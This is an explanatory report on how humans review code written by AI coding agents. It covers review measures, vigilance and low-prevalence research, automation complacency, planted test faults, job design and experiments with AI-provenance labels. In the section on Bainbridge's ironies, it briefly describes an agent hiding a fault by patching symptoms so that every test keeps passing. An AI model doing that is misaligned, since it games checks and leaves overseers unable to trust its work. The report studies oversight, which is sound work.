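# Human review of AI-written software: how well it works, what the job is like, and how the work is divided

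## What code review is and how AI changed the job

In code review, a person reads a proposed change to a program before it is added. Software teams do this partly to catch mistakes and partly so that more than one person knows how the program works. For most of its history, programmers reviewed code written by other programmers. That began to change around 2025 as coding agents spread. These AI systems read and edit a codebase (a program's full set of source files), run tests, and can propose changes with little human direction. Agents now write much of the new code at many companies, and engineers increasingly check code instead of writing it.

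### One change, from request to merge

Suppose a hotel-booking site overcharges some guests. The program counts nights by taking the hours between two midnights, dividing by 24 and rounding up. On the night the clocks go back, that gap is 25 hours, so a guest who stays one night pays for two. A guest complains, and customer support writes a ticket, an entry in the company's list of work to do.

A few years ago an engineer would have found the division and rewritten it by hand. Today the engineer may well paste the ticket into a coding agent. The agent searches the codebase, replaces the division with a count of calendar dates, and adds and runs a test for the night in question.

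The engineer then opens a pull request (PR), a set of proposed code changes submitted for checking before it joins the shared codebase. A PR has a written description and a diff, which shows the lines the change removes and adds. Opening the PR also starts the automated tests, small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They would fail if the new count gave a wrong answer for an ordinary weekend, but they can't catch a problem that nobody thought to test for.

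Next a reviewer, usually a colleague who knows that part of the program, reads the diff. Suppose she remembers that the refund code has its own copy of the old division. If the PR is merged unchanged, a guest who cancels that one-night stay will get two nights' money back after paying for one. Every test passes because none covers refunds on that date. The diff looks fine too, because the faulty line is in a file the agent didn't change.

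She leaves a comment, the engineer has the agent fix the refund code, and the PR comes back to her. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) calls each cycle of submission and checking a review round. A change needs one or more rounds. Once the reviewer approves the PR, someone merges it into the shared codebase, and the company can release the fix to the live site.

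### From inspection meetings to pull requests

Code review used to be much more formal and time-consuming. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM set out a formal procedure called code inspection, in which a group went through a program line by line in long meetings. In the university course slides *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Zhang (2025) divides the traditional process into six stages: planning, an overview meeting, individual preparation with checklists, the inspection meeting, rework by the author, and a follow-up to confirm the fixes.

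Inspections found defects, but they were slow and hard to organise. One estimate from that period put the time lost to scheduling at 20% of the whole interval. It is also unclear whether the meetings were worthwhile. Beller and colleagues cite several studies in which meetings did not improve defect finding, and one in which they did. Companies had struggled so badly to adopt inspections that Rigby (2014), in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, found it surprising that most large, successful open-source projects had adopted peer review. Those projects had dropped the meeting. In the Apache project, for instance, people frequently reviewed small changes by email, with short, independent comments.

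Companies moved the same way and built tools for it, such as CodeFlow at Microsoft and Phabricator at Facebook. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) gave the new style its usual definition, which is informal, tool-based review done as a regular part of the work. It often involves just two people, the author and one reviewer.

Code review was often incomplete even before AI arrived. Beller and colleagues looked at more than 30 mature open-source projects that claimed to review every change and found only two that did.

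### What reviewers hope to find and what they find

Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 Microsoft employees as they reviewed code, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the most common reason for reviewing code, and 44% of the programmers put it first. Another 39% put first improving the code in ways that don't affect correctness, such as choosing clearer names or removing dead code. Programmers also hoped to find better solutions, pass on knowledge and keep the team aware of changes. Another aim was shared ownership, where more than one person knows each part of the program well enough to look after it.

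The comments did not match that ranking. Only 14% were about defects, mostly small logic errors. Of the 78 defect comments, six were about high-level problems and five were about security. The largest group, at 29%, was code improvements, followed by questions and answers about what the change was for.

That second group explains much of why reviewers find few defects. Interviewees said their main difficulty was understanding the change, and survey respondents said finding defects requires more understanding than any other purpose of review. About 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mostly deeper and more likely to catch subtle faults. The reviewer in the hotel example caught the refund error because she already knew the refund code, and someone who didn't know it could have missed the error even after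 reading the whole diff carefully.

Comments are only an indirect measure of what review accomplishes, so Beller and colleagues examined the code instead. They classified more than 1,400 changes that people made during review in two open-source projects that require it, a code-quality tool and a molecular simulation package. About three quarters of the changes made the code easier to read or maintain without altering what it did. Functional fixes made up roughly 19% to 31%, depending on the sample. Earlier research on company and university code had found a similar 75:25 split.

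Both studies were done when people wrote the code, and the split may well be different for code written by agents. But they show that review was never mainly a way to find bugs. A team that hands review to a machine because the machine finds bugs is replacing only one of review's several functions.

### Three jobs with one name

People now use the word "review" for three jobs. In author-side review, engineers check their own agent's output before asking anyone else to look at it. In peer review, someone other than the person who submitted the PR checks it. The newest job is approving a PR that an AI reviewer has already checked.

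When engineers typed their own code, they learned how it worked by writing it, so author-side review was hardly a separate task. An engineer who has delegated the hotel fix knows what the fix was supposed to do, but has to read the diff to find out what the agent did. They also want to finish the task. Author-side review usually isn't recorded, so an outsider can't tell whether the engineer spent an hour on the agent's code or glanced at it.

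The peer reviewer starts with less knowledge and more independence. Traditionally, she could also ask the author about the code. Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees estimated that they talked to the author in person in 20% to 40% of reviews. That conversation may be less useful for an AI-authored PR (one whose code was written mostly by an AI system, whoever submits it). The submitter can explain the request, but perhaps not why the code was written the way it was.

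In the third job, a person decides how far to rely on an automated review, meaning comments or approval from an AI reviewer or other bot. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's 2026 account of how it uses its Claude models internally, describes an automated Claude reviewer that reads every proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic checked the tool against the company's own history and concluded that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. Those bugs had all got past the existing checks, so the tool evidently finds things that people miss. A person deciding whether to rely on the tool also needs to know how many faults people would catch and it would not, but the analysis has no figure for that.

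A PR can go through all three checks or only one. The second and third checks can look identical on the PR page, since each may end in a single human approval. Evidence about one check may not apply to the others.

### How much of the code AI writes

Anthropic, which has published the most carefully explained figure, reports that as of May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the lines merged into its production codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company considers this conservative because its attribution method has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. Ducellier (2026) repeated the 90% figure in October in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, which covered Anthropic's filing to go public.

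In April 2026, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's engineers still have to approve that code.

Outside the leading laboratories and the largest companies, estimates of AI's share of code are lower and less certain. Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" an average of 42% of their code in 2025. That is a looser standard than Anthropic's count of merged lines. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports a 2026 survey by the toolmaker JetBrains, which found that AI wrote 47% of new code and that 90% of developers used coding agents every week. EconoTimes notes that nobody has measured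 AI's share across the whole industry.

These percentages measure who wrote the code, not who decided what to build. Claude writes nearly all the code at Anthropic but "leads" only 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work, according to a company figure that Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The gap fits Anthropic's description of its engineers, who direct and review while Claude writes the code. Anthropic expects people to stop writing code altogether once AI-written code is as good as theirs, and it already calls human review a bottleneck.

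### What good oversight means

Checking code well has three parts. The first is detecting defects, including those outside the diff. The second is understanding, which means that someone on the team can say how the code works and why it is built that way, and could repair it at short notice. The third is accountability, which means that a particular person had the power to refuse the change, can explain why it went in and takes responsibility if it fails.

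A team can have one of these without the others. An AI reviewer might spot the refund error without anyone on the team learning how the site counts nights. An engineer might approve the PR unread and be formally accountable for code they couldn't explain. One Anthropic employee describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". That lack of understanding can occur even if every reviewer, human and AI, has been catching bugs at a good rate.

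### What the common measures capture and miss

Companies and researchers rarely observe these qualities directly. They rely on what review tools record, and each of the usual measures leaves something out.

The approval rate is the share of PRs that reviewers accept. Suppose five out of 100 PRs contain a serious fault. A perfect reviewer approves the other 95 at first sight, and a reviewer who reads nothing approves all 100. If the agents improve and only one PR in 100 is faulty, the perfect reviewer approves 99. A rise from 95% to 99% could therefore mean that the code got better or that the reviewers stopped paying attention. High rates were also common before AI. In two of the three samples that Beller and colleagues drew, more than half of the tasks passed review without a single change.

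Comment counts seem closer to a measure of effort, but they are still imperfect. Researchers can use them to separate substantive reviews, in which a human wrote at least one comment, from silent approvals, in which a human approved without commenting. A reviewer may still approve silently after reading every line and finding nothing wrong, or comment only on formatting. Beller and colleagues found that code authors and reviewers discarded 7% to 35% of review suggestions, and that 10% to 22% of the changes made during review did not follow from any written comment. They also found that larger changes led to more rework, so comment counts may rise only because PRs are getting larger.

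The same ambiguity affects a much larger and more recent dataset. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) tracked 718 firms and estimated the effects of AI tools from differences in when the firms adopted them. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. These changes could mean that reviewers were being diligent, or that the code was worse or harder to follow. Chen and Stratton treat them as a bottleneck that stops faster coding from producing more finished software.

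Time to review usually means the time between submission and approval, much of which can be waiting. A PR that sits untouched for two days and then gets thirty seconds of attention counts as a two-day review. Reading time is also hard to interpret, because people who know the code finish sooner and give better feedback, as Bacchelli and Bird found. A very short time on a very large diff is still a bad sign, since nobody can read thousands of lines in a minute.

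Reverted changes are merged changes that a team later undoes. Unlike the other three measures, this one reflects what happened after the code was merged. It counts only faults that somebody noticed, traced to a particular PR and fixed by undoing that PR. If the refund error had been merged, the company might have found it months later and corrected it with a new PR, which would not have counted as a revert. The measure also misses security holes that nobody has discovered and working code that no one on the team can understand.

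None of the four gives the most important measure of detection, the share of existing faults that reviewers find. Calculating it requires knowing how many faults the code contained before review. Experimenters therefore plant known faults, called seeded defects, in the code. If they plant ten and a reviewer reports six, the detection rate is 60%, at least for the kinds of faults they planted.

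## What theories of vigilance and job design predict

Long before coding agents existed, psychologists studied people who check for rare faults, including radar operators, airport screeners, radiologists and pilots. Their results suggest that reviewers will catch a smaller share of faults as agents make fewer of them. Research on job design suggests that many engineers will find reviewing less motivating than writing code. Most of this research was not about software, and some of it applies to code review much better than the rest.

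### Hits, false alarms and the decision threshold

A reviewer's hit rate is the share of faulty changes she flags, and her false alarm rate is the share of sound changes she flags. Judging a reviewer requires both, because someone who flags every change has a perfect hit rate but doesn't separate faulty changes from sound ones.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology since the 1960s, explains a reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate with two quantities. Sensitivity is how well she can tell faulty changes from sound ones. The decision threshold, or criterion, is how much evidence she needs before she objects. Faulty changes usually make her more suspicious than sound ones do, but the two groups overlap. If she raises her threshold, she therefore objects to fewer sound changes (false alarms) but also to fewer faulty ones (hits).

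Sensitivity, here the ability to tell faulty code from sound code, is usually measured as d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound changes. Her d′ is 0.52 − (−1.28), or 1.8. Now suppose she grows more reluctant to object and wrongly flags only 2%. If her sensitivity stays the same, her hit rate drops to 40%, and she misses twice as many faults as before.

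The formula assumes that suspicion varies as much for faulty items as for sound ones. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, explains that this assumption fails for X-ray images and recommends an adjusted measure. The assumption may fail for code too, so the figures above are only an illustration.

### Watching for something that seldom happens

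During the Second World War, British airmen who searched radar screens for German submarines missed more of them the longer they were on watch, despite good training and an obvious reason to pay attention. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial, one step a second. They had to report the occasional jump of two steps.

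Detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session and then declined more slowly, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and have found it in many other simple tasks. At least half of the decline usually happens within the first 15 minutes.

Fatigue often doesn't explain why people miss more signals over time. The National Academies review describes many experiments in which people's sensitivity stayed steady but their threshold for reporting a signal rose, perhaps because they learned how rare the signals were. Sensitivity fell mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals, a fast pace or a heavy memory load.

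Results for complicated tasks conflict. In one experiment, people who monitored three displays at once got worse from the first signal. In others, people monitored six to 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout.

Airport screening is closer to code review than watching a clock face is, because screeners search cluttered images for many kinds of threat. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, a four-month study at an international airport, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) let 22 screeners work for up to an hour at a stretch while another 19 kept to the usual 20 minutes. In the group working up to an hour, the hit rate stayed level over a session when the workload was low or average. It fell when the workload was high, as screeners sped up at the expense of accuracy.

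An earlier airport study described by Buser and colleagues found the same pattern. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. The newer study probably understates the problem for people who can't take a break, because its screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions averaged about 35 minutes.

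### Why people miss rare targets

People miss more targets the longer they watch, which is called the vigilance decrement. They also miss more when targets are rare, even at the start of a session. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner named this the low-prevalence effect after the experiment in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), in which volunteers searched artificial baggage images. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the volunteers became about four times as likely to miss a target.

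Expertise doesn't stop people from missing more targets when targets are rare. WBUR's *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They’re Rare* (2011) reported that radiologists missed 12% of cancers when half the scans contained one, and 30% when cancers were as rare as in ordinary screening.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a large effect, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. There was no clear difference in these effects between professionals and novices. The true rise in thresholds may be smaller, because less precise studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

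A leading account explains the effect with two thresholds: how suspicious an item must look before the searcher calls it a target, and how long the searcher keeps looking before giving up. In code review, a reviewer who expects sound code may see an odd line and assume there is a reason for it, or she may stop before opening a related file. In the hotel example from the previous section, stopping early is the greater danger, because the refund error is in a file that the agent never touched.

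Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when experimenters told people after every item whether they had been right. In recent experiments on spotting road hazards and cancerous blood cells, the effect disappeared without such feedback. Reviewers seldom find out soon after approving code whether they were right, so the laboratory figures may overstate the shift among them.

In some sorting tasks without feedback, people have done the opposite, widening their idea of a target as real targets became scarce. A reviewer who did this would start objecting to trivial things. But feedback in code review is uneven, because the author will tell her within the hour if she objects to sound code, whereas she may never learn about a fault she missed. I expect this to make reviewers more reluctant to object, but these experiments did not test it.

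People may be worst at finding the rarest kinds of fault. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from about 200 million rounds of a phone game about airport screening. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a code reviewer could catch ordinary logic errors but miss most of the rarer faults, such as security holes.

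### Better code, more missed faults

This example, with invented figures, shows how code can improve while more faults get through. At first, 10% of changes are faulty and reviewers catch 70% of the faults, so 3 faults get through per 100 changes. Then the agents improve and the fault rate falls to 2%, but reviewers have come to expect sound code and catch only 40% of the faults, so 1.2 get through per 100 changes. Finally, the agents produce three times as many changes, so 3.6 faults get through where 3 did at first.

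| | Changes | Faulty | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early agents | 1,000 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Better agents | 1,000 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Better agents, triple the volume | 3,000 | 60 | 24 | 36 |

If the volume of changes stays the same, the improvement in the agents outweighs the decline in the reviewers, and fewer faults go undetected. When the volume rises, the share of changes with an undetected fault still falls from 3% to 1.2%, but the number of undetected faults in the company's product rises from 30 to 36.

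That result depends on the catch rate. If reviewers caught half of the 60 faults, the number getting through would stay at 30, and if they caught 55%, it would fall to 27. A fall in the catch rate from 70% to 40% is also somewhat pessimistic. Caruso and colleagues report that miss rates in the laboratory typically rise from 10% to 30% or 40%, and researchers usually produce that rise with a much larger drop in how often targets appear than one from 10% to 2%.

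The stricter threshold can be sensible, depending on how serious the faults are. The reviewer in the d′ example at first wrongly flagged 10% of sound changes. If she kept that threshold after the agents improved, she would raise 98 false alarms in 1,000 changes and catch 14 faults. With the stricter one, she raises about 20 false alarms and catches eight faults. She spares her colleagues about 78 false alarms but misses six more faults, which is reasonable if the faults are misaligned buttons and terrible if they expose customers' card numbers.

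### Trusting a machine that is usually right

The low-prevalence effect can occur no matter who or what produced the items. Automation complacency, however, comes from a belief about the source. People check a machine's output less because the machine is usually right.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the evidence in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). In the classic experiments, people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes failed to respond to a fault. People missed many more failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They did well when monitoring the gauges was their only task.

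Complacency seems to arise when other work competes for a person's attention, as it normally does for an engineer with a queue of PRs and her own agents to supervise. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. They also reviewed two kinds of error that people make with automated advice: overlooking a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and following the machine's advice when it is wrong. An engineer who approves PRs after an AI reviewer has checked them could make either mistake.

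Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the word "complacency". They argued that a person with limited time should check a reliable machine less often, so missing a failure doesn't prove that she checked too little. To show that, researchers would first have to work out how much checking was right. Trust calibration means matching the amount of checking to how reliable the code is. This is difficult with coding agents, because an agent may be excellent at one task and poor at another, and the next model may behave differently.

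A third way for scrutiny to fall is habituation, in which a person pays less attention after seeing many similar items, whether or not the items have improved. All three would produce quicker approvals and fewer comments, so researchers can't tell from changes in approval alone which one is the cause.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the remaining part harder. She was writing about chemical plants, steel mills and flight decks. Designers see operators as unreliable and try to replace them, but leave them the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Operators must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

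Automation makes both monitoring and taking over harder. Citing Mackworth's work, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. Operators are also likely to have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than before but get less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training. The first generation of operators to monitor automated systems had learned by doing the work by hand, but their successors would not.

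Another irony is that when a company installs a machine because it makes better decisions than a person, the person assigned to check it can hardly tell whether each decision is correct. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. A coding agent can similarly hide a fault by patching one symptom after another so that every test keeps passing.

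The argument about skill fits software well, since many of today's reviewers learned to program by hand. The argument about checking fits less well, because Bainbridge's operators had to judge a running process in real time, whereas a reviewer can leave a pull request open overnight, run the code, write another test or ask a second agent to try to break it. Confirming that a program gives the right answer can also be easier than writing it. But an engineer called at 3 a.m. to repair a broken payment system that an agent wrote is much closer to Bainbridge's operator.

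### How well the theories fit code review

Of these theories, the vigilance decrement fits code review least well. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in vigilance experiments look for brief signals, while experts in screening examine images that stay in view until the expert moves on. A diff also stays in view, so a reviewer who loses concentration can scroll back up, take a break or finish the next day.

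Vigilance theory can mislead people who apply it to a job without studying the job itself. European airport rules limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes, and Buser and colleagues say the limit probably came from vigilance research instead of studies of baggage screening. In their own study, screeners stayed accurate for longer than that unless the workload was high, and they suggest considering a limit of 30 or 40 minutes. For code review, this suggests that a long queue is a bigger concern than a long session.

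The low-prevalence effect is more likely to apply to code review, because it appears in skilled people looking at images that stay in view. The tasks still differ in important ways. A baggage screener knows roughly what a gun looks like, whereas faulty code may look ordinary and be wrong only because it doesn't do what the business needs. Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees mainly had trouble understanding the change, which in signal detection terms is a problem of sensitivity. Lowering the threshold for flagging a fault would mostly give a confused reviewer more false alarms.

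A code reviewer can also ask why a line is there, suspend judgment and change her mind, while most laboratory tasks require a quick yes or no. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* attributes some misses in those tasks to people getting so used to pressing the "absent" key that they press it too soon. A reviewer writing a paragraph about a design is unlikely to slip in that way, but one clicking "approve" on the thirtieth small PR of the day might.

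Reviewers of human-written code also often had clumsy names and needless complexity to comment on. This gave them a reason to read closely, and they may have found bugs along the way. If agents write tidy code, reviewers have less reason to read closely.

The theory of complacency requires the fewest assumptions to apply to reviewing AI-written code, because it describes how people oversee a mostly reliable machine when they have too much else to do. However, the classic experiments measured how often people failed to notice a gauge reading, and did not test whether they could understand a program.

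### Planting false threats

Real threats are rare in airport baggage, so airports add false ones. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. According to Buser, this happens to about 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners then learn whether they found the false threat. At the airport in the four-month study, staff also screened every such bag again in case it held a real threat.

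The US Transportation Security Administration said in *Threat Image Projection* that it used the technique to keep officers "focused and attentive", evaluate individuals and shape their training. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) note in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that it also gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

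The evidence that inserted targets improve detection comes mostly from laboratories. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to a search task, including teams of two and enforced delays. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only a burst of frequent targets with feedback helped, and that it also increased false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested something closer to the airport system. They asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. They added 50 trials with feedback, either in a block or, as at airports, scattered through the task. Both versions raised the hit rate on the ordinary trials without increasing false alarms. The students also took slightly longer to decide that a T was absent, 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76.

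Their later experiments were less encouraging for using the method on code. When students looked for two different letters, the benefit for each depended on how often that letter had appeared in the added trials. Eye tracking showed that the students looked sooner at shapes that resembled the planted target but did not inspect more of the display. A company that planted only one kind of bug, such as missing checks for empty values, might therefore train its reviewers to find that kind and little else.

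Adding a second reader may help as much as inserting test cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a study in which inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images.

Projected images can also look unrealistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of them. Judging by the ratings, 34% of such images contained a visible artefact or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. A screener who learns to spot the fakes may score well without getting better at finding real weapons. Still, Buser concluded from a large airport dataset that the scores can be a reliable and valid measure of real threat detection if each screener has seen about 100 false threats.

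A software team would struggle to reach that number. If a reviewer reads ten PRs a day and 2% contain a planted fault, she will need 500 working days, about two years, to see 100 of them. In the earlier example of 3,000 changes, restoring a 10% fault rate would take about 267 extra faulty changes. Each could take many minutes to read, while an X-ray image takes seconds, and someone would have to make sure that no planted fault reached customers. Planted faults seem more practical for occasionally testing how well a team reviews than for keeping reviewers alert every day.

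### Why reviewing may be a worse job

Bainbridge also worried about morale. A monitor who lacks the skill to take over has a job that is both boring and highly responsible, which Bainbridge considered one of the worst combinations. The job characteristics model, which Hackman and Oldham tested in *Motivation through the Design of Work* (1976), lets researchers compare such a job with the one it replaced. People rate their work from 1 to 7 on five characteristics. The table gives invented scores for an engineer who writes code and one who spends the day reviewing other people's PRs.

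| Characteristic | Meaning | Writing | Reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | The work uses different abilities | 6 | 4 |
| Task identity | The worker completes a whole, recognisable piece of work | 6 | 2 |
| Task significance | The work affects other people | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomy | The worker decides how and when to do it | 6 | 3 |
| Feedback | The work itself shows how well it went | 6 | 2 |

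Hackman and Oldham combined the ratings into a motivating potential score:

Score = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

On a scale from 1 to 343, the writing job scores 17/3 × 6 × 6 = 204 and the reviewing job scores 11/3 × 3 × 2 = 22. The formula averages variety, identity and significance on the theory that they can make up for one another in making work feel meaningful. Autonomy gives people a sense of responsibility, and through feedback they learn the results of their work. The formula multiplies by both, so a very low score on either one greatly lowers the total.

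Multiplying the scores is the least successful part of the model. Fried and Ferris reviewed nearly 200 studies in *The Validity of the Job Characteristics Model* (1987) and found that adding the five scores predicted outcomes better. Under addition, the writing job gets 29 out of 35 and the reviewing job gets 16. The writing job therefore scores less than twice as high as the reviewing job, compared with nine times as high under the original formula.

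The claim that these characteristics go with job satisfaction has held up well. Loher and colleagues (1985) put the correlation at about 0.39. Humphrey, Nahrgang and Morgeson (2007) combined 259 studies and found that a somewhat longer list of motivating characteristics accounted for about a third of the variation in job satisfaction. Links to objective measures of performance are weaker. Much of the evidence also comes from questionnaires in which the same people rated their jobs and their satisfaction, so part of the correlation may arise because contented people rate everything higher.

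Hackman and Oldham expected the effect to be strongest in people who want to learn and develop at work. Around 1980, Couger and Zawacki surveyed computing staff with a version of Hackman and Oldham's questionnaire and found that this desire was unusually strong among programmers. If that is still true, programmers may mind losing a varied job more than most people would.

But the invented scores describe someone who only reviews. An engineer who takes the hotel complaint, directs an agent, checks its work and sees the fix go live still completes a whole piece of work. With scores of 5, 6, 5, 5 and 5, that job would get 133. So the model doesn't predict that everyone who stops typing code will be unhappy, and it explains little of the fatigue that some reviewers report.

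These scores suggest that improving the job could start with feedback. A team could tell reviewers what happened to the changes they approved, including faults that surfaced months later. If that raised the feedback rating from 2 to 4, the reviewing job's score would double from 22 to 44 under the original formula, or rise from 16 to 18 under simple addition.

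## Experiments on how people judge code labelled as AI-written

Automation complacency depends on what a person believes about the source of the work, so experimenters can test for it by changing only that belief. Two groups of reviewers read the same code, one with a provenance label (a notice of whether code was written by a person or with AI) and the other with a different label or none. If the groups behave differently, the label should be the cause.

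In the experiments below, people were on average either more cautious or no different when they thought AI had written the code. If reviewers were complacent about AI, they should have been more lenient. Reviewers in the survey *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also reported being cautious. They said they were less willing to accept AI-generated changes without further explanation, even when the automated tests passed.

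### How long reviewers look

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files. The files averaged 77 lines, and participants had up to ten minutes for each. People had written all of the code, which came from open-source projects and predated ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The researchers added some faults and labelled some segments as written by CodeForgeAI, a fictional chatbot. They showed each segment with the label to some participants and without it to others, so they could compare the time people spent on identical lines.

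Participants looked at code labelled as AI-written for an estimated 39% longer, with a 95% credible interval from 9% to 75%. The difference was negligible for short, simple segments. The label added about 5 seconds to the 15 seconds participants normally spent on a six-line segment with nested conditions. For a more complex segment of 25 lines, it added 15 seconds, an increase of 60%.

The label did not change how far readers' eyes jumped from one resting point to the next. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming, so Khojah and colleagues concluded that people spent more time but were no more thorough. This one measure is limited evidence for that conclusion, because someone who reads a difficult condition in the code three times may make jumps of the same length as someone who reads it once, but has arguably been more thorough.

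It is also unclear whether the mention of AI caused the extra time. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and the labelled lines were highlighted. Fourteen participants said they had used the prompt, some to check that the code did what was asked and others to learn what the code was for. Reviewers might spend longer on highlighted code that comes with a prompt, whoever wrote it.

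In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 participants said they had judged all the code by the same criteria. The other 12 had looked for different things in the labelled code, depending on their opinion of AI. Those who trusted AI more expected sound logic but untidy code and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less looked for logic errors. A label could therefore lead two reviewers to find different faults without changing the average number they find.

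One game developer said that strangely complex code from a person probably had a reason behind it, but that the same code from an AI would immediately look suspicious. Reviewers who expect sound code may excuse an odd line, as suggested in the previous section, but this developer seems to do so only when a person wrote it.

Bertram and colleagues tried the reverse arrangement in 2020, before today's language models. Automatic repair tools wrote every patch (a small change that fixes a fault), but some patches were labelled as human-written. According to Khojah and colleagues, reviewers who thought a patch was machine-made looked less at the code and more at its tests. The length of their eye movements did not change in that experiment either.

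### What reviewers think of the author

*Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,026 engineers each judged a piece of Python code that another engineer had supposedly written with or without AI. Everyone saw the same code, but participants rated the author's competence 9% lower when they believed the author had used AI.

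In *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025), engineers' average rating of a programmer's competence fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale, or 0.31 standard deviations, when the programmer was said to have used AI. The drop was 0.83 points for female programmers and 0.41 for male ones. Ratings of the code itself averaged 7.02 in one condition and 6.90 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance.

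Microsoft researchers then looked for the same penalty among their own company's engineers and did not find it. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 engineers each review four short pieces of code. The description of each change ended with a sentence stating whether AI had helped generate the code. Participants could comment on the code, and the researchers later required at least one comment. They then rated the code's quality, readability and security, along with the code author's ability and character.

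The AI notice changed competence ratings by −0.034 on a standardised scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.061. The penalty that Acar and colleagues found would be about −0.28 on that scale, well outside the interval. The notice had no detectable effect on ratings of the code, the number of comments or any other outcome.

The most likely explanation for the conflict is that the two groups of engineers differed in experience with AI. In the study by Acar and colleagues, participants who had not adopted AI tools rated authors who used AI 0.90 points lower, while those who had adopted them showed no significant change. Butler and colleagues give these effects as 0.46 and 0.02 standard deviations. The company that Acar and colleagues studied had installed an AI coding assistant on every engineer's computer, but after a year only 41% had tried it. At Microsoft, 97.8% of participants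 used AI to generate code at least occasionally.

If the same two penalties applied at Microsoft, the overall penalty would be roughly 0.03 standard deviations (0.978 × 0.02 + 0.022 × 0.46). The Microsoft estimate was 0.07, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero in a study of this size. The two experiments' results are therefore fairly consistent once participants' use of AI is taken into account. In both experiments, an AI notice did not lower ratings of the code.

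The penalty may not disappear as more people use AI, because the engineers who adopted the assistant may have thought well of AI beforehand. Butler and colleagues also cite 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, on tasks from analytics to creative writing, in which people trusted others less for disclosing AI use. That penalty was smaller among people favourable to technology but did not vanish.

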